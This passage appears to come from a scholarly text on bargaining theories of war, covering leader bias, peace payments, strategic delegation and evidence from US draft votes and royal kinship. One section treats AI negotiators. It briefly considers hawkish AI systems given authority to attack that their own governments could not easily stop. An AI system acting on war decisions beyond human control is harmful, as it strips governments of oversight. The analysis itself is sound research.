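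Beviá and Corchón find that a payment that prevents war always exists if the poorer state holds at least 2.9% of the joint wealth. To gauge roughly how much payments help, they draw the degree of inequality and the cost of war at random. War breaks out in 39% of cases without payments and in 5% with them. These percentages describe the model and do not estimate how often real wars occur, but they show how much a payment can reduce war without any enforcement. The model also weakens Proposition 4, which requires states to turn all their wealth into military strength, because it makes war possible between unbiased states even when the odds of winning are proportional to effort.

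Beviá and Corchón point to a long history of such payments. They report that Rome paid Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 of silver to end his siege in 409, and that Attila collected 13,000 pounds of gold from the eastern empire during the 440s. The emperor Justinian bought a five-year truce from Persia in 541 for 5,000 pounds of gold, though an earlier "everlasting" peace between the two empires lasted only ten years.

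In other models, these payments do not always prevent war. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2019), states choose between producing goods and producing weapons. Transfers without commitment can improve the prospects for peace there, but war remains the only stable outcome for some initial distributions of resources.

In Jackson and Morelli's model, the two leaders meet only once. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time and find that war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay. A long peace under a biased autocrat is therefore weak evidence that he will never choose war.

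### How bias relates to the cost share

Political bias and the cost share λ both describe a leader who feels less than the country does, but they have different consequences for peace. The difference becomes clear from the room for a deal, meaning the most that leader 1 will pay minus the least that leader 2 will accept. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

Cw₁ + Cw₂/B₂ − (1 − p₂)Gw₂(B₁ − 1/B₂).

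In the main example, the bargaining range is 20 when both leaders are unbiased, the same amount the war would destroy, as in Fearon's account. If only leader 2 has a bias of 3, the range is 10 + 3.3 − 13.3 = 0, which leaves only one deal. If both leaders have a bias of 3, it is −40, which leaves none.

The first two terms are the costs the leaders feel. Leader 2's bias of 3 acts on them like a cost share of one third. The last term is the part of the leaders' gains from war that a one-way payment cannot replace. Jackson and Morelli's single bias number therefore narrows the room for a deal by discounting the destruction, and can close that room by adding a private gain.

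If a leader discounts only the destruction, the second effect disappears. He behaves like an unbiased leader facing a smaller C, and the room for a deal is

λ₁Cw₁ + λ₂Cw₂.

As in the simpler bargaining model, this bargaining range narrows but never disappears while the cost shares are above zero. Liu also calls λ "political bias", but with full information this bias cannot rule out peace by itself, while Jackson and Morelli's can.

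So it matters a great deal which losses the leader escapes. In the cost-share model, he escapes some of the destruction but feels the loss of the disputed prize as much as any citizen. Suppose instead that he feels only a third of every loss, including provinces surrendered and tribute paid, but still enjoys his full share of any gain. His bias is then 3. A ruler may well be in that position if his own estates lie far from the border and his soldiers come from other people's families. If the other leader is biased too, this insulation from the costs of war is enough to make a deal impossible, even if the ruler has no special desire for glory.

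### Bribes, mutual plunder and glory

The model's results depend heavily on how leaders value a transfer. In Jackson and Morelli's version, leader 2 gets the same large share of tribute as of plunder. They say in a note that their results hold qualitatively if leaders instead value all transfers at their ordinary share. The numbers change a lot, though. In the main example, the leader with a bias of 3 would need a payment of 30 to give up war, but the unbiased leader 1 would still pay only 10. The highest bias that a payment can satisfy falls from 3 to 2. If state 2 is certain to win, a sufficiently biased leader would fight whatever he is offered, whereas in the original version some payment could always stop him. This less peaceful version may be more realistic, because tribute usually goes through a treasury, watched by accountants and a legislature, and plunder often does not.

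State 1 could also bribe leader 2 instead of paying his country. Suppose he holds a tenth of his country's wealth of 100 and would get three tenths of any gains, so that he has 10 in peace and expects to have 13 from war. State 1 would have to transfer 10 to his country to give him the missing 3, but it could pay him the 3 directly.

Jackson and Morelli leave such bribes out of the model, but at the end of their paper they agree that a direct payment to a leader would have more effect than one to his country. They also note that two biased leaders would like to make payments to each other. Each bears only part of what his country pays out and keeps a large part of what comes in, so in their words the two "could loot each other's countries". They call this plausible within the model, though it may seem contrived, and think it deserves further study. They add that neither practice would eliminate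 war completely, because the leaders' biases might be too high.

That seems right if only one state pays. If both leaders have a bias of 3, state 1 could pay off leader 2, but leader 1 would still want war. The model implies, however, that payments in both directions could prevent it. If each state hands over what it would lose to plunder on average, which is 20 in the example, each leader gets 100 − 20 + 60 = 140, compared with 130 from war. Every such swap gives the leaders the same expected plunder as war without the destruction, so both prefer it however biased they are, provided that the treaty binds them and that neither likes risk for its own sake.

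War between biased leaders in this model therefore requires that they can enrich themselves by conquest but not by treaty. In practice this is often true. Citizens would probably ask why their treasury was sending 20 abroad and getting 20 back, with much of it going to the ruler, whereas rulers can use a war to justify taxes, seizures and secret contracts. This would be less true of a warlord like Alaric, whose followers presumably had little say over the gold. Beviá and Corchón, whose leaders are unbiased, imagine a summit at which the two leaders sign a non-aggression treaty and one of them secretly receives the transfer.

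Jackson and Morelli say that they treat every motive as financial, including glory, power and personal ambition. This keeps the model simple but makes every private gain proportional to what the country wins. If the country has nothing to win, G is zero and no leader wants war, however biased. The model therefore can't represent a president who would fight over a worthless island because he wants to be a wartime president on election day.

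It also leaves out the extra glory of winning a province in battle. Jackson and Morelli write that adding fixed costs or benefits of war would change their qualitative analysis little. That is reasonable for benefits that go to the country, but the private gain g from the simpler bargaining model describes a leader's fixed private benefit better than B does.

The bias B is also hard to measure in practice. Jackson and Morelli suggest estimating leaders' biases from data, either directly or through political variables such as the type of regime. A researcher who infers a leader's bias from the wars the leader started cannot use it to explain those wars, so the estimate must come from other evidence, such as who receives the spoils and who pays the taxes.

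As in Davis's model, a country that could freely compensate its own leader for keeping the peace would do so. Jackson and Morelli agree that war would not happen if everyone involved could make transfers and commit to them, and that "some imperfection in the bargaining is needed" for war. In their survey, they list the difference between leaders' and citizens' interests as a cause of war separate from Fearon's three. But they add in a note that this cause may depend on a commitment problem within the country, because citizens cannot write a contract with their leader that both will keep. They also suggest that citizens may leave the bias in place because a more hawkish leader gets them better terms.

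## Why a country may choose a biased leader or AI negotiator

To see when citizens gain from a more hawkish leader, Jackson and Morelli work out which bias an unbiased citizen would choose.

If the two states cannot make transfers, that citizen wants an unbiased leader, because the leader decides only whether to fight and an unbiased leader decides as the citizen would. A binding treaty with a transfer changes this, because the leader's bias also affects how much the other state has to pay for peace.

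### One hawk and one dove

In the main example, two equally matched countries each have wealth of 100 and expect to have 90 after a war. If each can choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3, their citizens can expect the following wealth, with state 1's figure first.

| | State 2 chooses bias 1 | State 2 chooses bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 chooses bias 1 | 100, 100 | 90, 110 |
| State 1 chooses bias 3 | 110, 90 | 90, 90 |

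As before, an unbiased leader pays off a biased one, whose country gains 10 without fighting, and two biased leaders fight. Game theorists call this kind of contest Hawk-Dove. An aggressive player takes the prize from one who yields, but two aggressive players hurt each other. Jackson and Morelli conclude that one country will choose a biased leader and the other will not.

If leader 2 has a bias of 3, state 1 does equally badly whether it pays or fights. With a bias of 2.9, he would settle for about 9.7, and state 1 would do better to pay than to fight.

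Jackson and Morelli's Proposition 5 lets both countries choose any bias at the same time. As long as each has some chance of winning, there is always a peaceful equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that leads to peace and that neither country would change on its own. In every peaceful equilibrium, neither leader has a bias below 1 and at least one has a bias above 1. In the example, when leader 2 is the more hawkish, these equilibria satisfy

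B₂ = 3/(2B₁ − 1).

If state 1's leader is unbiased, state 2 chooses a bias of 3 and collects 10. If state 1's leader has a bias of 1.25, state 2 chooses a bias of 2 and collects 5. If both leaders have a bias of 1.5, neither state pays. A moderately hawkish leader can therefore also protect his country from having to pay.

War can also occur in equilibrium. Suppose both leaders have a bias of 5, so that leader 2 demands 14. An unbiased leader 1 would refuse to pay that much, and a leader meek enough to pay it would leave his country worse off than a war would. Neither country gains by choosing a different leader, so they fight. This can happen only if each country's expected plunder (20 here) is greater than the destruction it suffers (10 here). Jackson and Morelli's statement of this condition omits G, but their formulas for the payments require it. They consider these equilibria less reasonable,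 because such an extreme bias makes sense only if the other side has chosen one too. If one country chooses first, war no longer occurs, because that country picks the highest bias at which the other will still pay rather than fight.

### When the spoils are uncertain

Citizens often choose a leader years before a crisis, without knowing what a war would be worth. In the version of Jackson and Morelli's model with uncertain spoils, state 2 chooses its leader first, and state 1 sees that choice before making its own. The winner of a war takes either 40% or 60% of the loser's wealth, and citizens do not know which when they choose.

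If they knew the spoils would be 40%, state 2 would choose a bias of 3. If they knew the spoils would be 60%, state 2 would choose a bias of 2, because larger spoils make any biased leader more demanding. In both cases state 2 would collect 10 and there would be no war.

Now suppose the smaller spoils have a probability of 90%. A leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 in those cases, but in the other 10% he demands about 16.7, state 1 refuses, and the countries fight. State 2's citizens can expect 108. A leader with a bias of 2 never causes a war, but he usually collects only 5, and the citizens can expect 105.5. The citizens do better with the leader with a bias of 3 whenever the smaller spoils have a probability above 80%, so in this example they will accept a risk of war of up to 20%.

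Jackson and Morelli conclude that transfers and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war, because their availability gives countries a reason to choose biased leaders. In their example, two countries that cannot make transfers would both choose unbiased leaders and never fight. But the same treaties also prevent wars when leaders are biased for other reasons, and the example does not show which effect is larger.

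Krainin and Slinkman reach a stronger conclusion for leaders who stay in power for a long time. If a country can select its leader, it always selects one biased toward war. When power is uneven, it may select an aggressive leader who eventually takes it into war, so a war that breaks out after a long peace may result from the country's deliberate choice of leader. They suggest that in civil wars, rebel groups that are particularly disadvantaged might choose aggressive leaders to bargain with the government.

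A simpler bargaining model by the economist Eric Rasmusen suggests why. Each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness wins a bigger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the bigger share loses more if talks break down, so it has less reason to be tough. Rebels who can expect little from a settlement have little to lose from a breakdown.

### Hawks whom voters did not intend to choose

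Elections can also favor hawkish policies that bring voters no benefit. In *A Model of Conflict and Leadership* (Bandyopadhyay, Chattopadhyay and Oak, 2022), an elected leader divides land between citizens and insurgents. The more land he keeps for citizens, the greater the losses from the insurgency, but an able leader can limit those losses. A leader of ability θ, which lies between 0 and 1, would serve voters best by keeping 1 + θ units of land, so abler leaders should keep more. Voters cannot see a leader's ability, so they take keeping more land as a sign of it.

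Suppose staying in office is worth 0.2 to the leader, in the same units as the land. Voters then do best to re-elect only leaders who keep at least 1.69. Leaders with ability between 0.22 and 0.69 all keep exactly 1.69, although a leader with ability 0.3 should keep only 1.3. If office is worth 0.35, the minimum for re-election rises to 1.8. Voters would be better off if they could credibly promise to re-elect everyone, but they can't, because they would want to dismiss any leader whose choice revealed low ability.

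Voters may also not know how much a leader personally values land. Natural hawks can then meet the standard more easily, and they are more likely to win re-election under a condition that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues consider plausible.

In this model, the insurgents make no offers, so a hawkish leader cannot win concessions from them. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore recommend making leaders accept settlements that a neutral body such as the UN proposes. They cite Carter's finding that dovish leaders who cannot run again start fewer conflicts than those who can, while hawks show no such difference. This fits their theory better than it fits Jackson and Morelli's, because a leader whom citizens chose as a bargaining tool should behave the same whether or not he can run again.

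### What makes delegation work

Strategic delegation is economists' term for choosing an agent whose preferences differ from one's own. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) builds on Thomas Schelling's 1956 idea that bargainers can commit to a demand because they would lose something by conceding. A union leader who would lose his post by accepting a raise below 5% can more convincingly hold out for 5% than a colleague who would lose nothing by accepting less.

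Jackson and Morelli connect their result to Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd's 1987 work on competing firms, in which owners may gain by giving managers goals other than profit. Suppose two firms in a simple market each earn 100 when their owners run them. If one owner hires a manager who cares about sales as well as profit, the manager produces more, the rival produces less, and the owner can earn up to 112.5 while the rival earns about 56. If both owners do this, each earns 72. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) also finds that firms choosing their output simultaneously would all earn more if none of them delegated.

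Delegation of this kind works only if the other side can see the agent's preferences. If state 1 cannot tell what kind of leader state 2 has, its payment cannot depend on state 2's choice of leader. State 2's citizens then gain nothing from a hawk, who would only start wars they do not want. They choose an unbiased leader, state 1 pays nothing, and there is peace.

Hidden preferences are dangerous, though, if state 2 has a hawk for some other reason. Suppose leader 2 has a bias of 2 with probability h and is otherwise unbiased. State 1 can always keep the peace by transferring 5 to state 2, which leaves state 1 with 95. If it transfers nothing, it can expect 100 − 10h. When h is below one half, state 1 does better to transfer nothing, and war breaks out with probability h. If state 1 could see the leader's bias, it would give the hawk 5 and avoid the war. State 2 cannot solve the problem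 by announcing that its leader is a hawk, because it would gain from saying so even if he were not.

The principal must also be unable to overrule the agent quietly. If state 1 refuses to pay, state 2's citizens would rather have 100 in peace than 90 after a war, so they would hold the hawk back if they could. State 1 can predict this and will refuse. The worst case is when nobody can hold the hawk back but state 1 believes somebody will, because state 1 then refuses and the war happens.

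### Setting the preferences of an AI system

Citizens have to choose from the politicians available, but a designer could set an AI system's preferences directly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes delegation as two games with the same moves, one with the agents' payoffs and the other with their principals' payoffs. In the war between two leaders with a bias of 3, for example, both leaders expect to gain and both countries expect to be worse off. Both sets of payoffs would matter in the same way if the agents were AI systems.

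To win concessions, a hawkish AI system would have to control the decision to fight. If a hawkish AI negotiator walks out of the talks but an unbiased government decides whether to go to war, the government will usually choose peace, so the other side can ignore the negotiator's demands. An AI commander with authority to attack would be more threatening, but its own government would also be less able to stop it.

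People may be reluctant to give up that much control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in multi-party bargaining, found that people preferred an AI adviser to a delegate that acted for them, even though the adviser took more effort to use. This may be because they valued control, or because they did not know how well the AI system performed, which the instructions deliberately left out. A government that uses its AI system only as an adviser still has an unbiased decision-maker, so it cannot use the system's toughness as a threat.

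A designer could also fail to give an AI the intended bias. State 2 does best with a bias just below 3, but if its designer aimed for 2.9 and the system turned out to have 3.2, it would demand about 10.6, and state 1 would fight instead of paying. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and depended on who had written the instructions. People differed considerably in their ability to make an agent pursue their aims, and Imas and colleagues warn of "specification hazard", the risk of instructing an agent badly.

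Experiments have produced mixed results on how tough people make their agents. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people bargain more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, perhaps because they have to decide before anyone's behavior angers them. But *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) cites a trading experiment in which participants designed agents closer to the self-interested players of game theory than to fair-minded people. Language models may be fairly accommodating by default. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a study in which language models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people demanded more and were refused more often.

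In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week, and some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively. Those instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. A seller represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item than one represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market with a median price of $12.

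This is weak evidence about war. Each agent's instructions were in its own prompt, so other agents could learn about them only from its messages, and failed talks meant a lost sale rather than a war. Strategic delegation theory also does not predict that a hidden instruction would win concessions.

### Visible or hidden settings

If other governments can see an AI system's settings, a government has a reason to make its system hawkish. War can then result from uncertain spoils, as in Jackson and Morelli's example, or from both governments choosing their settings at the same time. Suppose each government chooses a bias of 1 or 2 without knowing the other's choice, and the settings become visible before bargaining starts. In the equilibrium where both governments follow the same strategy, each chooses a bias of 2 half the time, and the probability of war is 25%.

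*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that can read each other's code and change their default behavior in ways that leave both sides better off. In the war example, two hawkish programs could recognize each other and draw lots for the spoils at the odds war would have given them. Both governments would then want hawkish programs, but each country could expect to keep 100. The paper calls its setting idealized. Governments would have to show each other their military systems' code and prove they were running it.

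Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should influence which agents people choose. They treat the choice of model as a game, using measured results from bargaining between 13 older language models. A platform that recommended pairs of models and rewarded users for following the advice could raise the users' combined gains by about 30%. A platform can do this because both users depend on it, but two hostile governments rarely depend on a common authority.

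If rivals cannot see an AI negotiator's settings, a country has no strategic reason to make it hawkish, but any hawkish system is more likely to cause a war than if its settings were visible. Hidden settings may also encourage governments to delegate decisions to AI. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), people delegated 42% of their decisions to AI when others could not tell they had done so and 38% when others could, although the experiment did not involve tough bargaining.

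Whether visible or hidden settings are more dangerous depends on how many AI negotiators would be hawkish even without a strategic reason. If governments would otherwise build unbiased systems, visible settings make war more likely. But leaders who profit from war might want systems that share their bias, and designers will make mistakes, so hidden settings seem more dangerous. Visible settings that are easy to change secretly may be little better than hidden ones, because the other side cannot trust what it sees.

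A state could in principle protect itself by refusing to look at the other side's settings, since a hawk wins no concessions if nobody knows it is a hawk. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which an informed AI system makes the side it helps worse off, and links this to Schelling's point that information can have negative value. That side would do better if the system could commit to staying silent, but once the system knows something useful, it has a reason to reveal it. A state that promised not to look would face the same problem, because once the other side had a hawk with a bias of 2, the state would do better to look and concede 5 than to lose 10 in a war.

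## Evidence on whether personal exposure changes leaders' decisions

All these models assume that leaders act differently when more of a war's cost falls on them. Testing that requires comparing decision-makers who differ in how much they stand to lose from war but are otherwise alike. If a politician takes money from an arms manufacturer and then votes for war, the money may have changed the vote, or the manufacturer may have backed someone who already favored war.

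*No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares the votes of US legislators who had draft-age sons with those of legislators who had draft-age daughters. Congress voted repeatedly on conscription during the two world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The draft took only men, so these measures could endanger a legislator's son but not a daughter. Because chance decides a child's sex, the two groups should otherwise vote alike.

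Legislators knew they were sending other people to fight. In 1917, Representative Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, calling it "a cowardly thing" to declare war and send young boys while members stayed exempt. The House rejected the proposal 130 to 86.

### Sons, daughters and the draft

McGuirk and colleagues found 248 votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974 and used newspaper reports to work out which side of each vote favored the draft, because the wording of a measure could mislead. Isolationists, for example, favored a 1917 amendment that let the president conscript 500,000 men if volunteers did not come forward within 90 days, because the original bill would have drafted men without calling for volunteers first. Other votes, such as those on exemptions for certain groups, were too ambiguous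 to classify. That left 140 usable votes, in which 2,287 legislators supported conscription 58% of the time.

The danger to a son was small but serious. About 1.2% of those who served in the four wars died in battle, which implies a risk of about 0.2% for each man who registered for the draft. Well-connected families could reduce their sons' risk. By one estimate, only about a quarter of the eligible men who later became judges or members of Congress served during the Vietnam War. But some legislators did lose sons, including Representative John Murdock in 1943.

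The main comparison covers 103 votes and the 1,427 legislators who had at least one child of about draft age. Those with a son of that age supported conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for those with only daughters of that age. Because family make-up can itself affect a politician's views, McGuirk and colleagues then compared legislators with the same number of sons and children. The gap was 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the other controls.

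This estimate depends on which sons count as exposed. McGuirk and colleagues included boys up to four years below the minimum draft age, because a war might last until they were old enough. Of the several cutoffs they tried, four years gives the largest effect. Most of the gap comes from these younger children. Among legislators whose children had already reached draft age, those with sons were only 2 to 5 points less supportive of conscription than those with daughters, a difference that could be due to chance. McGuirk and colleagues suggest this difference is small because older daughters often had husbands whom the army could draft. Legislators with daughters and no sons supported conscription less when a daughter was of draft age (61%) than when none was (67%). The explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were no data on sons-in-law.

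Sons-in-law matter much less in a comparison among legislators who each had exactly one son, some just below the maximum draft age and some just above it. Opinions might change gradually as a son grows older, but only the draft should cause a sudden change at the legal limit. McGuirk and colleagues fitted a line to the votes on each side of the limit and measured the gap between the lines at that point, a method called regression discontinuity. Support for conscription was 18.8 points higher among legislators whose sons were just above the limit. For legislators with one daughter, the gap at the same age was almost exactly zero. It was as large as 10 points in some versions with further controls, but never statistically distinguishable from zero.

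Legislators with sons may still differ from those with daughters in unmeasured ways. McGuirk and colleagues therefore followed 711 legislators who were in Congress when their children entered or left the draft-age range. Comparing each legislator at different times removes the influence of constant factors, such as ideology or the character of the home district. Having a draft-age son still lowered support for conscription by 6 to 11 points relative to having a draft-age daughter. By comparison, legislators were about 11 points more likely to support conscription when the president belonged to their own party.

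### Self-interest or learning

A legislator with a draft-age son may oppose conscription to protect his son. He may also oppose it on principle, because worrying about his son led him to study the draft and its effects on other families. The two motives predict different behavior once his youngest son is too old for the draft. If he was only protecting his son, he no longer has a reason to oppose conscription, but if he was acting on what he learned about other families, he should still oppose it, or change his mind only slowly, because what he learned remains true.

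McGuirk and colleagues tested whether personal exposure changes legislators' votes by comparing those whose youngest son passed the maximum draft age with those whose youngest daughter did. The gap in support for conscription between the two groups was steady until the children reached the limit. Legislators were 12.7 percentage points more likely to support conscription a year after their son passed the limit than a year before. The maximum age varied between 25 and 45 from vote to vote, so the change does not simply reflect sons reaching a particular birthday.

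The direction of the change supports self-interest as an explanation, but the size of the change is uncertain. With all controls included, the estimate for the year after the legal limit is 12.5 points, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 25. The estimate is about 4 points a year later, 12 the year after that, and smaller from then on. Some legislators may also have learned about the draft and then forgotten, although forgetting is unlikely to begin so soon after the legal limit.

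Self-interest here includes love for one's child. A legislator who fears for a son feels part of the war's cost that other legislators do not, so his cost share λ is higher. The ageing-out test suggests that λ falls when the danger passes, and that having felt the cost does little to make a legislator consider the same cost when it falls on others.

### Draft votes and war votes

McGuirk and colleagues also classified votes by identifying well-known hawks and doves in each Congress and counting a vote as hawkish if it matched the hawks' side. On draft measures, legislators with exposed sons were again about 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote with the hawks. On more than a thousand other votes that divided hawks from doves, the difference was about 1 percentage point or less and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

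Legislators with sons at risk opposed the draft, but there is no sign that they opposed hawkish policy in general. This is the main limit on what we can learn about war from the study. The other votes covered every subject on which hawks and doves divided, so an effect only on votes to authorize or pay for a war might not show up.

A legislator can protect a son from combat by voting for less war or by voting to fill the army with volunteers. In 1970, the Hatfield–Goldwater amendment proposed raising military pay to attract enough volunteers to end the draft. A senator could support it to keep his son out of Vietnam while still supporting the war. If personal exposure mainly leads politicians to shift the risk to other families, it may do little to prevent war.

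McGuirk and colleagues put more weight on the effect of personal exposure. They estimate that supporters of conscription, who won 88 of the 103 votes in the main comparison, would have lost 30 of those 88 if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son. The 30 include the Hatfield–Goldwater amendment and a 1971 attempt in the Senate to withdraw from Southeast Asia, two years before the peace accords. McGuirk and colleagues reached this number by counting the votes in which legislators with draft-age sons were on the losing side. They acknowledge that this holds everything else constant, including the content of the bills. If every senator had had a draft-age son, the president would probably have sent the Senate different bills.

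Most of the votes also concerned how to raise troops for a war that had already begun. None gave legislators a choice between war and a particular settlement, which is the choice in the bargaining models. The study therefore shows that personal exposure can change a legislator's vote, but not whether it would have prevented any of the four wars.

### How voters responded

If voters punish legislators who put private interests first, elections might correct some of the bias. McGuirk and colleagues use a model in which good politicians always do what voters want and bad ones sometimes pursue a private benefit instead. A bad politician gives up that benefit when keeping office is worth more to him. Having a son at risk makes opposing the draft more attractive to him, so he should lose votes when the draft is popular and gain them when it is not.

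Public support for the draft fell from about 70% in 1945 to about 20% in 2003. McGuirk and colleagues looked at senators, a third of whom face election every two years. During the First World War, senators about to face voters seemed somewhat more supportive of the draft than other senators, though most of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. During the Korean and Vietnam wars, they were about 5 points less supportive.

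The re-election results broadly follow the same pattern. Legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election during the First World War, but there was no clear difference during the Second. The Cold War estimate is positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the First World War penalty is therefore well supported, and other things about American elections changed over those fifty years.

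That penalty raises the question of which legislators were biased. Voters in 1918 seem to have thought it was those with sons, because they opposed a popular policy for private reasons. A legislator with a draft-age son had more at stake than the average citizen, since many citizens had nobody at risk. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, such a legislator may have had a bias below 1, while one without children may have had a bias above 1. McGuirk and colleagues say it is unclear which group better represented voters. The gap between the two groups shows that private stakes matter, but not how far either group was from what the country wanted.

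### Veterans and royal relatives

Military service is another form of exposure, but veterans differ from parents of draft-age sons because their own danger is usually over. In *Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?*, Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver (2002) compared the share of veterans in the US executive and legislature with the disputes the United States started between 1816 and 1992. When more veterans held office, the country started fewer disputes but used more force once a dispute had begun.

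Veterans' knowledge of what force can and cannot do seems to explain this pattern better than their bearing a larger share of war's cost. A leader who merely felt more of the cost should be reluctant both to start a fight and to escalate it. This evidence is also weaker than that from Congress, because voters chose the veterans and the share of veterans in office changed slowly, along with much else about the country.

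Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) found in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* that the leaders most likely to start disputes had served in the military without seeing combat. This suggests that military service by itself does not make leaders cautious. But people who seek or avoid combat may already differ in their willingness to take risks, so the comparison cannot show that combat changed leaders.

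Kings offer a different test, because many of them had relatives on foreign thrones. A king who cares about the cousin he is about to attack counts part of the enemy's losses as his own. Suppose that the leaders in the first bargaining example, whose range ran from 0.50 to 0.70, also give a weight k to how the other side does. The range then runs

from p − (c₁ + kc₂)/(1 − k) to p + (c₂ + kc₁)/(1 − k).

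With k = 0.2, the range runs from 0.45 to 0.75. It is 50% wider than before because each leader dislikes the other's losses and also minds less about giving him a larger share.

As McGuirk and colleagues report, Seth Benzell and Kevin Cooke found that family ties between monarchs contributed to the decline in how often European states went to war between 1495 and 1918. Rulers arranged marriages partly to make peace, so less fighting between related rulers would be weak evidence that kinship prevented war. Benzell and Cooke therefore studied the deaths of relatives that two rulers shared, which weakened the tie for reasons unrelated to the rulers' quarrels. War became more frequent after these deaths.

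This evidence is closer to the bargaining models than the votes in Congress are, because the outcome is war itself and the monarchs often decided on it. Kinship may also have reduced war by giving rulers more reliable information about each other, which would ease Fearon's information problem without changing anyone's costs of war. Kinship did not always prevent war. George V and Wilhelm II were first cousins, and their countries went to war in 1914, though by then neither man decided alone.

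A ruler's personal characteristics can affect the likelihood of war even when rulers are equally exposed to its costs. McGuirk and colleagues also cite Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish's finding that European states ruled by queens were more likely to experience conflict than those ruled by kings.

### What happens to leaders who lose

Leaders can also lose their office, their freedom or their life because of a war. British prime minister Anthony Eden resigned within months of the failed Suez operation of 1956, whereas Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait in 1991 and stayed in power for twelve more years. If Kant was right that accountability makes leaders careful, leaders who can be removed as Eden was should be less likely to start wars than leaders like Saddam.

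But punishment can also make a leader afraid to settle. According to *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström 2011), Germany's leaders in the First World War believed that signing a peace agreement would lead to their downfall. Suppose that conceding makes a leader 10 percentage points more likely to lose office than fighting would. If he could retire safely, his loss is 0.1 and avoiding the risk is worth 0.01 to him. If he would face prison or death, his loss is 1 and avoiding the risk is worth 0.10. When both leaders have a cost share of 0.2, private gains from fighting above 0.04 leave no room for a deal, so only the leader who could retire safely can still settle.

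In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) model a leader who concedes more readily the less his hold on office depends on the outcome of the conflict and the less he has to fear after leaving office. They argue that democratic leaders are less exposed in both ways, and they find that the same reasoning helps predict which kinds of non-democracy become involved in war.

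Debs and Goemans's explanation of peace between democracies is almost the reverse of Kant's. Kant argued that citizens keep the peace because they suffer from war, while Debs and Goemans argue that democratic leaders keep it because they can lose without great harm to themselves. Both explanations can be true, but they have different policy implications. Harsher punishment for leaders who fight losing wars would increase their share of war's harms, but it might also lead a leader who is already losing to keep fighting.

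### The democratic peace as a test of bias

Jackson and Morelli attribute the democratic peace to democratic leaders being less biased toward war. In their account, both leaders' biases determine whether a deal is possible, which explains why the opponent matters. Kant's argument does not explain this.

If bias falls steadily as a country becomes more democratic, however, half-democratic countries should be more prone to war than full democracies and less prone than dictatorships. In Jackson and Morelli's main example, the room for a deal shrinks from 20 between unbiased leaders to −15 when both have a bias of 2 and −62.5 when both have a bias of 4, so two dictators should have the most trouble keeping the peace.

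Baliga and colleagues found a different pattern. Using a standard index that rates political systems from −10 to 10, they classed countries as dictatorships below −3, limited democracies from −3 to 3, and full democracies above 3. Britain counts as a limited democracy until 1879, because few people could vote, and Germany counts as one in 1914. They then looked at militarized disputes between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2000, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They mainly compared each pair with itself as its political systems changed, so permanent features such as distance and old enmities do not affect the result.

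Pairs of full democracies had the fewest disputes and pairs of limited democracies the most. In one version of the analysis, two limited democracies have a 0.75% chance of a dispute in a given year, and the chance is about 35% lower for two dictatorships and 95% lower for two full democracies. In another version, which allows comparisons between pairs, the reductions are 59% and 74%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the order of the three is the same in both versions. Baliga and colleagues also tried 24 definitions of a limited democracy. Pairs of limited democracies were always the most prone to disputes, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

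The pattern is strongest before 1945. After that there were few limited democracies, and the only clear difference is between them and pairs of full democracies. Baliga and colleagues also found no evidence of a democratic peace before the First World War, in line with an earlier study. So the evidence for the democratic peace, which the bias theory is supposed to explain, comes mostly from the last century, when alliances and nuclear weapons also kept many democracies from fighting each other.

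Their own explanation is that leaders attack partly out of fear. Suppose a typical citizen loses 0.4 from aggression, gains 0.2 from catching a peaceful rival off guard, and loses 0.6 from being caught off guard. Against a peaceful rival, he prefers peace, worth 0, to aggression, worth −0.2. Against an aggressive rival, he prefers aggression, worth −0.4, to peace, worth −0.6. In a full democracy, such citizens can remove a leader for attacking without need or for being weak in the face of a threat. The leader of a limited democracy has to fear only a hawkish minority that punishes weakness, and a dictator has to fear neither group.

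Two further estimates fit this account. When a country changes from a dictatorship to a full democracy, the probability of a dispute with a full democracy falls by about 90%, but the probability of a dispute with a dictatorship falls by only about 12%. If citizens are reluctant to go to war, as Kant argued, the second figure should be larger, unless they become much less reluctant when they feel threatened.

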